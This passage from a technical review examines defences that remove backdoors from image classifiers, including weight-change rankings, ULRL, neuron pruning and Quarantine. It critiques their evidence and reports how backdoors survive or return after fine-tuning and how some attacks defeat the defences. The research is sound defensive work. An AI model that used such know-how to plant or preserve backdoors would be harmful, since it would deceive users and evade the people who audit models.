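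Both comparisons are between networks, so they don't show that backdoor neurons receive more gradient than other neurons in the same network. A maximum also depends on a single neuron.

The explanation of why accuracy falls has a bigger gap. Clean accuracy is accuracy on images without a trigger, so a neuron's response to triggered images doesn't affect it. The whole loss must therefore come from the small changes in clean responses and any changes to the final layer. These changes could cause it if many of them push towards the same class, which would fit the collapse to the target label.

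### Do the neurons that move carry the backdoor?

A high NWC score shows that a neuron moved, so Lin and colleagues needed a separate measure of its role in the backdoor. They used trigger-activated change (TAC), which is how much the trigger changes a neuron's output on average:

$$\mathrm{TAC}^{(l)k} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h^{(l)k}(T(x)) - h^{(l)k}(x)\right]$$

where $h^{(l)k}$ is the output of neuron $k$ in layer $l$ and $T$ adds the trigger. A defender can't compute TAC without knowing the trigger, but an experimenter can use it to check other measures.

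They took the top few per cent of neurons by TAC and counted how many were also in the top few per cent by NWC. They did the same for rankings from four earlier defences, including the mask from Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. NWC had the largest overlap at every cut-off, but the overlap is still modest. It stays below 80% when each ranking selects 60% of the neurons, and a random selection would overlap by 60%. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, likewise conclude that methods based on clean unlearning identify only a limited share of high-TAC neurons.

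TAC is also an imperfect standard because it measures how strongly a neuron reacts to the trigger, and a neuron can react strongly without affecting the prediction much.

Removing weights is a more direct test. Lin and colleagues went back to the original backdoored network and zeroed weights in the neurons with the highest NWC, adding neurons until ASR first fell to 0.05% or less. In one version they zeroed every weight in the selected neurons, and in another only the 70% of those weights that had changed most. ASR was 0.00% in every case below.

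| Attack | CA before | CA, whole neurons zeroed | CA, most-changed weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32% | 69.53% | 80.94% |
| Blended | 93.47% | 76.13% | 82.72% |
| LF | 93.19% | 76.41% | 82.42% |
| SSBA | 92.88% | 74.55% | 83.10% |

Zeroing whole neurons lowers accuracy by 6 to 11 points more than zeroing selected weights. The neurons that change most therefore also contribute a good deal to performance on clean inputs, and the backdoor seems to depend mostly on only some of their weights.

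This is better evidence than the corresponding test by Li and colleagues because the network clearly still works, classifying 81% of clean images correctly. They pruned the least-changed neurons, which left their networks with 12% to 41% accuracy.

But the numbers also fit a less specific explanation, that the network has stopped predicting "aeroplane" altogether. That would reduce ASR to zero and lower CA by about 10 points, because aeroplanes make up 10% of the test images. In the last column, CA drops by between 9.8 and 10.8 points for all four attacks.

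The 0.05% cut-off makes this outcome likely. A CIFAR-10 network with 91% accuracy misclassifies 9% of images. Those errors are spread over nine wrong classes, so even without a backdoor it would label roughly 1% of other images as aeroplanes. Reducing ASR to 0.05% means suppressing those ordinary mistakes as well. Lin and colleagues report only overall accuracy, not the accuracy for each class that would show whether the zeroed network can still recognise real aeroplanes. By contrast, when Li and colleagues pruned 41 neurons from their BadNets network, CA fell by only 1.2 points, so that network must still have recognised most aeroplanes.

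### Part of the backdoor comes back

After zeroing the weights, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on clean images with correct labels. CA recovered to around 91%, and ASR rose from zero to 1.69% for BadNets, 5.57% for LF, 6.39% for Blended and 7.6% for SSBA. The BadNets figure is close to the ordinary error rate and may not involve the trigger. The other three are high enough to suggest that some of the response to the trigger returned, even without triggers in the fine-tuning images.

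Their full defence adds a penalty on large gradients during fine-tuning, which kept ASR between 1.37% and 2.64% for these four attacks. That result depends on the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.01 and the same penalty, ASR after fine-tuning was 29.33% for Blended and 37.03% for LF.

Gentle fine-tuning makes only small changes, so the weights that were not zeroed must still hold a large part of these two backdoors. This fits the idea that zeroing removes connections to the aeroplane score but leaves much of the trigger detector in place. The network has to rebuild those connections to recognise aeroplanes again, and the trigger can then use them too. Larger fine-tuning steps may change the detector enough to prevent this.

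### Important to the backdoor, or just important?

A neuron might have a high score in both runs simply because it matters to the network's output. The last convolutional layer feeds the class scores almost directly, so it is possible to see how this would work. Let $w_k$ be the weights of neuron $k$, $v_{kc}$ the weight that connects it to the score of class $c$, and $\bar h$ the layer's input, averaged over positions in the image. If we ignore any activation function between this layer and the scores, an image with label $y$ gives the gradient

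$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k} = \left(\sum_c p_c\, v_{kc} - v_{ky}\right)\bar h$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. The input $\bar h$ is the same for every neuron in the layer. For any one image, a neuron moves further than its neighbours only because of its connections to the class scores.

Suppose clean unlearning has made the network classify a picture of a cat as an aeroplane. The term in brackets is then close to $v_{k,\text{aeroplane}} - v_{k,\text{cat}}$. In poison unlearning, a triggered picture of a cat has the label "aeroplane". Once the network classifies it as a cat, the term is close to $v_{k,\text{cat}} - v_{k,\text{aeroplane}}$, which has the same size and the opposite sign. The weights of a neuron strongly connected to the aeroplane score therefore change a lot in both runs, in roughly opposite directions.

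This calculation produces the correlation without assuming that any neuron detects the trigger. It assumes only that both runs move images into or out of the same class. It also explains why responses to triggered images rise in one run and fall in the other. The explanation is incomplete, because it predicts that responses to clean images should also move noticeably, and Lin and colleagues saw little change in them. Earlier layers, whose weights also change, may be responsible for the difference.

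A network without a backdoor would be the obvious control. Lin and colleagues apply their defence to clean networks, but only to check how much it reduces accuracy, and the reduction is very small. They also plot a clean network's activations against its NWC scores from clean unlearning. The scores still range from near zero to about 2, so some neurons' weights evidently change much more than others' even without a backdoor.

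Neither test shows whether the correlation would also appear in a network without a backdoor. One way to check would be to make a clean network unlearn a single class, such as aeroplanes, and see whether the neurons whose weights change most are also the ones that change most when it unlearns all classes. If they are, the correlation isn't specific to backdoors. Running poison unlearning on a clean network would be a worse control, because the network's ASR is already below the 10% stopping point.

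The closest available evidence comes from the same group's *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which ran gradient ascent on random noise with random labels. The NWC scores again correlated positively with those from poison unlearning, for both BadNets and Blended. The noise contained neither ordinary objects nor the trigger, so a neuron's score must depend heavily on its place in the network rather than on the data. This favours general importance, but the backdoor could still play a role, since a backdoored network may assign much of the noise to the target class.

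*Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* also reports what happens after pruning the neurons that moved most on noise, before any repair:

| Attack | CA before | CA after pruning | ASR after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32% | 84.98% | 1.56% |
| Blended | 93.47% | 69.08% | 4.71% |
| LF | 93.19% | 54.15% | 0.83% |
| SSBA | 92.88% | 40.58% | 0.02% |

The ranking works fairly well for BadNets, since the backdoor is gone and the network loses only six points of accuracy. The SSBA network loses more than half its accuracy, far more than it would lose by forgetting one class. The neurons whose weights change most in that network are important to nearly everything it does.

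### Can both claims be right?

Li and colleagues and Lin and colleagues disagree about which neurons change most, but they measured different things in different parts of the network. Li and colleagues looked at the feature maps (the outputs of filters) that a triggered image produced in the second residual block of a ResNet-18. After unlearning, the clean features had faded, though not completely, and the backdoor features were almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues measured weights in the last convolutional layer.

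The difference in layers probably explains much of the apparent conflict. A trigger detector in an earlier layer could change little while the neurons connecting it to the target class change a lot, in which case both observations would be correct. This would also match the finding by Zhu and colleagues that forgetting with random labels changes the layers nearest the output most. Comparing each layer's NWC score with the change in its response to the trigger, across all layers of one network, would test this directly.

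A backdoor can survive even when its neurons have high NWC scores, because their weights can change in a direction that strengthens it. The rising responses to triggered images mean that this happens in the last convolutional layer, and Min and colleagues describe similar behaviour in the final layer. This explanation doesn't justify pruning the neurons that change least, which is the rule Li and colleagues gave for their method without the recovery step.

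Shared neurons also make the two claims easier to reconcile. If one neuron serves both tasks, it can score high because its clean weights changed, even if the weights that respond to the trigger did not. Zeroing individual weights does less damage, which suggests that such sharing is common. Sharing is also compatible with the separation by direction in weight space that *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* reports.

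Measuring absolute change also affects the ranking. A neuron whose weights have a total size of 10 and change by 1 scores higher than one whose weights have a total size of 0.5 and change by 0.5, although the first has changed by a tenth and the second may have changed completely. Comparisons between layers are even less reliable. A first-layer filter for colour images has 27 weights and a filter in the last convolutional layer has 4,608, so each first-layer weight would have to change about 170 times as much to reach the same score. Dividing by the original size of the weights would give a different order, possibly one that better fits the claim that backdoor neurons change least.

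The learning rate and stopping point could also matter. Lin and colleagues take small steps and stop as soon as accuracy reaches 10%. Unlearning for longer or with larger steps can push the loss very high, and the neurons that change first may not be the ones that have changed most by the end. This is a guess, because Lin and colleagues measured NWC at only one unlearning rate.

The two pruning tests are compatible even if they select entirely different neurons, because a defender can disable a backdoor at any of several layers. Pruning the least-changed neurons might remove the detector, and pruning the most-changed ones might remove its connection to the target class. ASR would fall in both cases, so a drop in ASR can't show which ranking finds "the" backdoor neurons.

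### When other researchers rerun the defences

If either ranking reliably picked out backdoor neurons, the defence built on it should work when other researchers test it. Li and colleagues tested Reconstructive Neuron Pruning on twelve attacks and reported an average attack success rate of 5.03%, with a clean accuracy of 92.18%. Lin and colleagues reran it on eight CIFAR-10 attacks and got 29.28% and 88.99%.

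ASR varied widely between attacks. It was below 8% for Input-aware, LF, Trojan and WaNet, but 24.97% for BadNets, 79.74% for Blended and 98.27% for SIG. For SIG, both CA and ASR were identical before and after the defence, so the defence seems to have pruned nothing important. Without SIG, the average ASR would be 19.43%.

Several differences in setup could explain the weaker results. Lin and colleagues adapted the original code to BackdoorBench, a shared benchmark with its own versions of the attacks, and used PreAct-ResNet18 instead of ResNet-18. They also gave Reconstructive Neuron Pruning 250 clean images, while Li and colleagues had used 500. They chose the smaller number because the method had performed badly with 2,500, the number they gave the other defences. It is hard to compare a defence fairly when it is this sensitive to the number of clean images, so the rerun is better evidence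 that the method is fragile than that its account of backdoor neurons is wrong.

The defence based on NWC did much better in the same comparison, with an average ASR of 2.18% and a CA of 91.70%. It was less effective when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the images. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because the backdoor neurons' weight changes are then less obvious. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning has the same weakness.

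Iwahana and colleagues later tested both defences on ResNet-18 against six attacks, giving each defence 5% of the training data. The table shows their averages alongside those from 2024, for CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset.

| Dataset | Test | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning: ASR | CA | NWC defence: ASR | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | 29.28% | 88.99% | 2.18% | 91.70% |
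| CIFAR-10 | 2025 | 62.65% | 93.56% | 47.38% | 79.76% |
| Traffic signs | 2024 | 56.97% | 97.81% | 0.93% | 97.43% |
| Traffic signs | 2025 | 14.45% | 87.60% | 74.99% | 93.18% |

On traffic signs, the ranking of the two defences reverses. Each paper introduces its own defence and compares it with existing ones, which may have been tuned less carefully. The 2025 tests also add Lira, which defeated both defences on CIFAR-10, and leave out LF, SIG and SSBA.

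A 2025 result is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that the neurons whose weights change most belong to the backdoor. On the CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets patch, the NWC defence, which zeroes the most-changed weights and then fine-tunes, reduced CA from 93.81% to 29.22% but left ASR at 91.38%. Lin and colleagues had reduced ASR to about 1% for the same type of attack. Poorly matched settings may explain the difference, since the defence zeroes a fixed share of neurons and that share was chosen for a different network. But if the ranking reliably put backdoor neurons first, a poorly chosen share should have reduced accuracy without leaving the trigger almost fully effective.

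## Weight changes in the final layer: the ULRL study

Lin and colleagues ranked the neurons of a convolutional layer by how much their weights changed, and Min and colleagues do something similar in the final layer, where each neuron produces the score for one class. Their defence, ULRL (short for "unlearn and relearn"), runs clean unlearning, finds the output neurons whose weights changed unusually, and resets them. It removes most backdoors, and the neurons it finds usually include the one for the target class. But this is weak evidence that backdoor weights change more easily than clean ones, because gradient ascent should strongly change the output neuron of whichever class absorbs the network's errors, even in a network without a backdoor.

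### How the method finds two neurons

Min and colleagues illustrate the method with a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker added a faint Blended trigger to 10% of the training images, with aeroplanes (class 0) as the target. The final layer has ten neurons. Each neuron has an offset and 512 weights, with one weight for each feature that the rest of the network computes. A neuron's weights form one row of the layer's weight matrix.

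Unlearning runs gradient ascent on 500 clean images, at a learning rate of 0.01, and changes the weights of the whole network. It is meant to stop when accuracy on those images falls below 20%. In the example, that accuracy was 89.8% for the first pass and 46.6% for the second, while accuracy on the test images fell to 27.98% and then 4.18%. Oddly, the network did better on the images it was unlearning, most likely because accuracy on those images is averaged over each pass, while the network is still getting worse, and test accuracy is measured at the end of the pass. With the batch size of 256 that Min and colleagues report for their experiments, the two passes take only four updates.

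The method then compares each row with its values before unlearning. If $\Delta_i$ is the total absolute change in row $i$, the row's score is

$$s_i = \frac{\left|\Delta_i - \mathrm{median}(\Delta)\right|}{\mathrm{median}_j\left|\Delta_j - \mathrm{median}(\Delta)\right|}$$

The denominator is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much a typical row differs from the middle one. Unlike a standard deviation, it hardly grows when one or two rows are extreme, so those rows still get high scores. The method flags up to two rows that score above 3.5.

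In the example, it flagged row 0, the target class, with a score of 23.20, and row 6, the frog class, with 12.43. These scores measure how unusual a row's change is, which can differ greatly from how large the change is. If the median row changed by 2.0 and the typical deviation from that was 0.1, a row that changed by 4.32 would score 23.2, though it changed only about twice as much as the median row. A row can also score high by changing unusually little.

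A high score doesn't always indicate the backdoor, either. For a BadNets network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the results still changed when Min and colleagues raised the maximum number of rows from five to ten, so the method must have flagged at least six rows, although the backdoor had only one target. Resetting only the top-ranked row cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 87.43% to 1.09%.

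### Clean, backdoor and irrelevant weights

Min and colleagues think that each neuron has a mixture of weights for clean features, backdoor features and features that matter to neither task. They predict that unlearning changes the backdoor weights a lot, while the clean weights stay stable and the irrelevant ones hardly change, because the network learned the backdoor from relatively few images.

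They also argue that changing the backdoor weights helps gradient ascent reach its goal of a higher loss, whatever the label of the clean image:

- If the image is not an aeroplane, a stronger backdoor contribution raises the aeroplane score, and the network is more likely to be wrong.
- If the image is an aeroplane, ascent can make the aeroplane score depend more on the trigger. The trigger is missing, so the score falls.

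In both cases the backdoor grows stronger as a side effect of making the network fail on clean images.

Elsewhere in the paper, Min and colleagues write that clean weights undergo "steady reductions", which seems to contradict the prediction that these weights stay stable. Both statements can hold if "stable" means only that clean weights change less than backdoor weights. Small reductions in many clean weights could then be enough to ruin accuracy, and the "resilience" of backdoor neurons would refer to their function rather than their weights.

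That reading is coherent, but the example doesn't test it. The score sums the changes to all 512 weights in a row, so it can't show which kind of weight changed. Min and colleagues also don't give the example's ASR after unlearning, which they would need to show that the backdoor had grown stronger.

The arithmetic of the final layer makes the prediction doubtful. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, write out how ordinary training updates a row. With the sign reversed for gradient ascent, an image with label $y$ and features $h$ changes the row of class $c$ by

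$$w_c \leftarrow w_c + \eta\,(p_c - \mathbb{1}[c=y])\,h$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $\mathbb{1}[c=y]$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. As in the linear worked example, a trigger feature that is only weakly active on clean images gets a much smaller weight change than a clean feature. If it is silent on those images, its weight doesn't change, and neither of the two cases applies.

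So the argument holds only if backdoor features are active on clean images. They may become active during unlearning, because the earlier layers change too. Wu and Wang describe how a backdoor neuron that is dormant on clean images can become active if its weights or offset grow. Its outgoing weights would then receive a gradient, and the first of the two cases would strengthen the backdoor. But this mechanism doesn't imply that backdoor weights were more malleable to begin with.

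The small number of poisoned images is also a poor explanation. If having fewer of them made backdoor weights easier to change, lighter poisoning should make those weights easier to find. Min and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, apparently for the same Blended attack, and the defence got worse as the rate fell. It left an ASR of 0.54% at 10% poisoning, 2.10% at 1%, and 14.50% at 0.1%, even though the backdoor at 0.1% had started at only 56.11%. The remaining ASR is only an indirect measure of how visible the weight changes were, but Lin and colleagues also suspected that those changes were less obvious at 1%.

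### The class that absorbs the errors

Min and colleagues don't discuss a simpler explanation for the two flagged rows, one that requires no special backdoor weights. It is an inference from the update formula, and nobody has tested it. When the network confidently gives an image the wrong class, gradient ascent pushes the wrong class's row up along the image's features and the correct class's row down by the same amount. Every class's own images push its row down, but its row is pushed up only if the network mistakes other images for that class. If most errors go to one class, hundreds of images push its row up.

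Suppose the network misclassifies 500 images, 50 from each class, all as either aeroplanes or frogs. If 295 go to aeroplanes and 205 to frogs, row 0 receives 295 upward pushes and 50 downward ones, a net of 245, and row 6 receives a net of 155. Each of the other eight rows receives only 50 downward pushes. If all pushes were equally large and lined up perfectly, rows 0 and 6 would exceed the typical change of 50 by 195 and 105, a ratio of 1.86, compared with 1.87 for the reported scores. This agreement is not evidence, because the split was chosen to match the scores, but the example shows that an uneven spread of errors could produce scores like these in any network.

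The accuracy of 4.18% means that at least 58% of the aeroplane images received another label, which fits a network with more than one absorbing class.

The change in row 0 fits less well. If the last layer's features are never negative, pushing a row up should raise its average weight. Min and colleagues did see a marked change in the average of row 6, but in row 0 the spread of the weights changed instead. However, their network computes the features by averaging the last block's output directly, and these features may be negative. Upward pushes would then raise some weights and lower others, which would widen the spread.

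The obvious control is to run the same unlearning on a clean network, which Min and colleagues didn't do. The nearest substitute is Wu and Wang's finding that disturbing a clean network's weights sent many of its errors to class 3. If gradient ascent does the same, row 3 of that network should get a high score with no backdoor present, though perhaps not as high as a target row, because the errors were less concentrated. An easier check would be to count how many clean images each class receives after unlearning and see whether the counts predict the scores.

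The flagged row usually matches the attacker's target, although the Blind attack, which manipulates the training loss, was an exception. Eleven of the twelve attacks had class 0 as their target, and for most of them the flagged row was row 0. For the other attack, a "semantic" backdoor that makes the network classify green cars as frogs without any added pattern, it was row 6. This seems to rule out that row 0 always changes most for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. But only two classes were ever targets, and they are the same two that the method flagged in the Blended example. These networks may tend to misclassify images as frogs anyway. Repeating one attack with each of the ten classes as its target would be a much better test.

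### A mark that exists before unlearning

There is good evidence that a backdoor affects the target row before any unlearning. Fields and colleagues looked only at the final layer's weights and found that the target row tends to have an unusually high average. In ordinary training, a row adds up features from images of its own class and subtracts features from images of other classes. Poisoned images come from every class but carry the target label, so the target row also adds up features from the other classes, which raises its average weight if features can't be negative.

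On traffic signs, this average completely separated 40 backdoored networks from 20 clean ones. The effect appeared both for a target class with 210 training images and for one with 2,250, so the extra images that poisoning adds to the target class don't cause it. But in a network that estimates age, the target row's average rose from such a low starting point that the row still didn't stand out.

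This suggests how the backdoor could determine which class the errors go to. If unlearning makes the features larger overall, the score of the class with the highest average weight rises most, which puts the target class ahead. The row's large weight change would then be a real but indirect effect of the backdoor, and the three kinds of weight would play no part in it. The change would be another consequence of the collapse to the target label that Li and colleagues saw in their unlearned networks.

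Not every backdoored model shows the mark. Fields and colleagues hid it by adding a penalty during the attacker's training, which lowered clean accuracy (CA) from 97.6% to 95.8% and ASR only from 99.1% to 98.3%. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) found no such shift in models that detect software defects, even when the attacker trained only the final layer and reached an ASR above 60%. The features may explain the difference, since the argument requires them to be non-negative. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a large research programme on detecting backdoors, includes the same condition in its description of the mark.

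### Resetting the rows is not enough

After flagging the rows, the defender returns to the original backdoored network, replaces the flagged rows with random values and trains the whole network on the 500 clean images with correct labels. A penalty keeps each new row $w_i$ from returning to the direction of the old one, $w_i^{\text{ori}}$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\right] + \alpha\sum_{i\in S}\frac{w_i\cdot w_i^{\text{ori}}}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_i^{\text{ori}}\rVert}$$

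Here $S$ is the set of flagged rows, $w$ is the final layer's weights and $\theta$ is all the other weights. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two rows. For a random row of 512 weights, the cosine typically starts within about 0.04 of zero. The penalty pushes it below zero, so the new row points partly away from the old one.

Over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 98.18% to a reported 1.23%. (The individual results average 1.32%, so two digits may be swapped.) The worst result was 11.56%, for an attack that leaves the poisoned images correctly labelled. Average CA rose by 0.66 points, but only because three networks started at around 84% and gained a lot from the extra training. In the other nine, CA fell by about one point on average. ULRL worked equally well on a vision transformer, with an average ASR of 0.55% over six attacks, and less well on VGG19,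 with an average of 9.96% over nine attacks.

These results show that the defence works but don't explain why it works. Min and colleagues also tried several variations on the Blended backdoor and compared ULRL with Feature Shift Tuning, an earlier defence that resets the entire final layer. Feature Shift Tuning uses a different penalty, the inner product, which depends on the length of the new row as well as its direction.

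| Rows reset | Penalty | ASR | CA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rows | Cosine | 0.54% | 91.83% |
| Flagged rows | None | 96.54% | 90.32% |
| Flagged rows | Inner product | 14.51% | 84.23% |
| Two random rows | Not stated | 57.78% | 91.54% |
| All ten rows | Not stated | 0.04% | 90.01% |
| All ten rows (Feature Shift Tuning) | Inner product | 11.50% | 91.75% |

In the second line, the defender had erased the aeroplane row completely and then trained on clean images only, yet the trigger still worked on 96.54% of images. The new row must have learned to respond to the trigger without any triggered images in training. This can happen if the earlier layers turn a triggered image into features like those of an aeroplane, because any row that responds to those features will then respond to triggered images too. Most of this backdoor therefore lies in the earlier layers, and the row that changed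 most in unlearning only connects it to the output.

WaNet followed the same pattern, with an ASR of 86.09% without the penalty and 0.06% with it. For BadNets the difference was smaller, 22.26% against 2.70%. Lin and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning can remove the BadNets backdoor without resetting anything, so the BadNets result gives little evidence about which rows matter.

The comparison with random rows gives some support to the choice of neurons. For Blended, resetting two random rows left an ASR of 57.78%, a hundred times the ASR after resetting the flagged rows. But a random pair has only a one in five chance of including the aeroplane row, so the test may show only that the aeroplane row has to be reset. Resetting all ten rows removed the backdoor more thoroughly than ULRL did but left CA 1.8 points lower, so for this backdoor, finding the right rows mainly preserves some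 accuracy.

It is unclear how the penalty stops the trigger. Training changes the whole network, so the earlier layers may learn a new representation of aeroplanes that triggered images no longer match. Or the new row may keep the part of its old direction needed to recognise real aeroplanes and reverse the rest. Only the second possibility would support the idea that a row contains separate clean and backdoor weights.

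Comparing the repaired network's inner activations with a clean network's would help decide between them, but Min and colleagues report only CA and ASR. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* makes this kind of comparison for ResNet-18 networks after several defences, using the backdoor existence coefficient, which is higher when more of the backdoor's features remain inside the network. The paper's own defence left networks much closer to clean ones than the other defences did, so networks that appear repaired can differ considerably in their inner activations.

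### Why two output neurons don't show concentration

ULRL resets at most two neurons, with 1,026 weights and offsets between them, in a network of about 11 million. That count doesn't measure the size of the backdoor, because the network can only predict "aeroplane" through the aeroplane neuron. Every backdoor with that target has to pass through it, including one that uses every neuron in the earlier layers. Ordinary recognition of aeroplanes depends on the same neuron, and this doesn't mean that the concept of an aeroplane takes up only 512 weights.

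Min and colleagues define a backdoor by a small set of responsible neurons and a small trigger that activates them, and this definition has the same problem. If the set may include output neurons, the aeroplane neuron alone is a small enough set in every network that can recognise aeroplanes. Only the trigger then separates a backdoored network from a clean one, and Xie and colleagues found effective triggers for clean networks as well. If the set may not include output neurons, the definition assumes that the backdoor occupies few neurons in the earlier layers, which ULRL never measures.

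## How few weights hold a backdoor: pruning, noise and weight-space tests

Step 2 of the usual argument, that a backdoor needs few weights, requires a test that doesn't depend on unlearning. Researchers have tested it by deleting parts of the network, disturbing the trigger, and subtracting a direction from the weights or features. In image classifiers, there is good evidence that deleting a small, well-chosen set of neurons disables many backdoors. There is much less evidence that the rest of the network contributes nothing to the backdoor, and whether a backdoor looks compact or diffuse can depend on the measure used.

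### Four things that can be few

Papers on backdoors call them "compact" or "localised" in at least four senses. The totals below are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| What is few | Total available | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 4,810 | Delete whole filters |
| Weights | About 11 million | Delete individual weights |
| Directions | About 11 million for weights, 512 for final features | Subtract one direction |
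| Input values | 3,072 | Change only part of the image |

A backdoor can be compact in one sense but not in another. Blend's trigger, for example, covers every pixel, but deleting a few neurons disables the backdoor. Similarly, a single direction in weight space can involve millions of weights, because it is a fixed proportion in which all the weights change together.

### Few neurons

Wu and Wang built their 2021 defence, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, on the sensitivity described earlier: small changes to the weights push a backdoored network towards the target label even without a trigger. The defence looks for neurons whose removal makes the network less sensitive. It gives each neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

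$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

on 500 clean images, where $w$ stands for the weights and $b$ for the offsets. The first term protects clean accuracy. The second is the clean loss under the most harmful disturbance within the limit $\epsilon$, which is 0.4 in the main experiments. The defender then deletes every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2 and doesn't retrain the network.

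On six ResNet-18 backdoors, the deletions reduced attack success rates (ASRs) to between 0.28% and 3.98% and lowered clean accuracy (CA) by 1.47 points on average. There was no fine-tuning, so only the deletions can explain the fall in ASR.

One of the six was an all-to-all attack, which sends different classes to different targets. Its ASR fell from 92.88% to 0.86%, while CA fell only from 94.10% to 92.79%. A network that simply stopped predicting one target class couldn't produce this result, but Lin and colleagues' zeroing test didn't rule out that explanation for its own result.

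The number of deleted neurons is a poor measure of the backdoor's size. Wu and Wang varied the disturbance limit, and the number of steps used to find the worst disturbance, for a Blend backdoor:

| Limit | Steps | Neurons deleted | ASR | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.19% | 93.62% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 188 | 13.40% | 93.07% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 1.06% | 92.95% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.46% | 93.44% |
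| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 5.30% | 93.57% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.34% | 94.28% |

Deleting 233 neurons, or 4.8% of the network, almost eliminates the backdoor, but deleting 296 neurons chosen differently leaves it working on nearly a third of images. Li and colleagues deleted 28 neurons, or 0.6% of a ResNet-18, for their Blend backdoor. Each successful deletion only puts an upper limit on how many neurons a defender must remove from that network.

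Deleting more neurons can restore the backdoor. In a BadNets network whose masks had received only 20 updates, removing the 4% of neurons with the lowest mask values reduced ASR to 6.28%. ASR rose again when more than 10% were removed, so some of the additional neurons were probably suppressing the backdoor.

The number of neurons that hold the backdoor also depends on the layer. In a small digit classifier, Wu and Wang deleted two neurons from the second layer, which reduced ASR to 0.43% and left CA at 99.04%. Deleting 150 neurons from the later fully connected layer left a higher ASR, 4.42%, and lowered CA to 92.48%. Evidently, a trigger signal that passes through a couple of filters can spread over many neurons in later layers.

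These are all image classifiers, and Li and colleagues' weaker results on BERT suggest that the findings may not carry over to language models.

### Robust to one change, fragile to another

A backdoor can survive gradient ascent and still be unusually sensitive to small weight changes, because the two findings concern different behaviours. In the sensitivity experiments, the trigger still works, but the backdoor also starts to activate on clean images.

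A single neuron with made-up numbers shows how this happens. Its weighted input is 4 on a clean image and 15 on a triggered one, and its offset is −5. The neuron is active when the weighted input plus the offset is positive. The table shows the effect of changing the weights and the offset by up to 40%, the limit in the main experiments.

| Change | Clean image | Triggered image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 − 5 = −1 | 15 − 5 = 10 |
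| Larger weights, smaller offset | 5.6 − 3 = 2.6 | 21 − 3 = 18 |
| Smaller weights, larger offset | 2.4 − 7 = −4.6 | 9 − 7 = 2 |

The trigger activates the neuron in every row, including the last, which is the worst case for the attacker. But the change in the middle row also activates the neuron on clean images. If the neuron feeds the target class strongly, the network starts to label clean images as the target class.

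Deletion, the third kind of change, sets the neuron's output to zero on every image, so the trigger fails however strongly the neuron responded to it. A backdoor that depends on few neurons should survive damage that misses them but fail when a defender finds and deletes them. The same backdoor can therefore survive gradient ascent and fail under targeted pruning.

### Few weights

The most extreme evidence for concentration comes from *Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which deleted individual weights. They trained a ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with a colour patch on 1% of the images. They then repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained on the poisoned data. About 34 rounds of this leave 0.05% of the weights.

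At that point the attack success rate was 94.49% and clean accuracy was 11.38%. A standard ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so roughly 135 remained. Randomly chosen weights didn't produce this result.

In the same experiment, both CA and ASR stayed close to their original values until about 90% of the weights were pruned. Clean classification therefore also needs fairly few weights, and the difference between backdoor and clean features appears only under extreme pruning.

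Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoor features are much more stable under pruning than clean ones, but their procedure retrains the network on poisoned images in every round. The result therefore shows that about 135 weights can learn the backdoor, not that the original network kept it in those weights. A tiny network trained on a hard task and an easy one would probably learn only the easy one.

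A second pruning method, SNIP, also produced such subnetworks. SNIP normally chooses which weights to keep before training begins. If Chen and colleagues used it that way, it can't have selected the surviving weights for holding a backdoor, because the network hadn't yet learned one.

The pruned network may also have started giving the target label to almost every image. With a CA of 11.38%, it could be doing so for as many as 98.6% of clean images.

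Reconstructing the trigger gives some evidence that the pruned network had not completely collapsed to predicting the target class. Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest pattern that would make the network assign clean images to that class, and found one with a total mask size of 40.4, compared with 25 pixels for the real patch. If the network had already given almost every clean image the target label, a nearly empty mask should have been enough.

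To choose the level of pruning, they compared each pruned network $\phi_1$ with a copy $\phi_2$ that had trained for ten more steps on the poisoned data. Their score is

$$S = \max_{a\in[0,1]} \mathcal{E}\big(a\phi_1+(1-a)\phi_2\big) - \frac{\mathcal{E}(\phi_1)+\mathcal{E}(\phi_2)}{2}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the training error. It measures how much worse the networks on the straight line between the two are than the endpoints. A high score means that ten steps moved the pruned network somewhere quite different, and the peak coincided with the highest ASR under extreme pruning. In two of ten runs on clean training data, the score wrongly indicated such a peak.

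The extra steps also weakened the backdoor, even though the training data contained the trigger. These steps kept the surviving connections and changed only their values, so a backdoor reduced to so few weights seems to depend on their exact values and is not especially stable under further training. Chen and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the pattern of surviving connections encodes most of the backdoor, but if the pattern were enough, the trigger should have kept working.

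### Few inputs, and noise on the trigger

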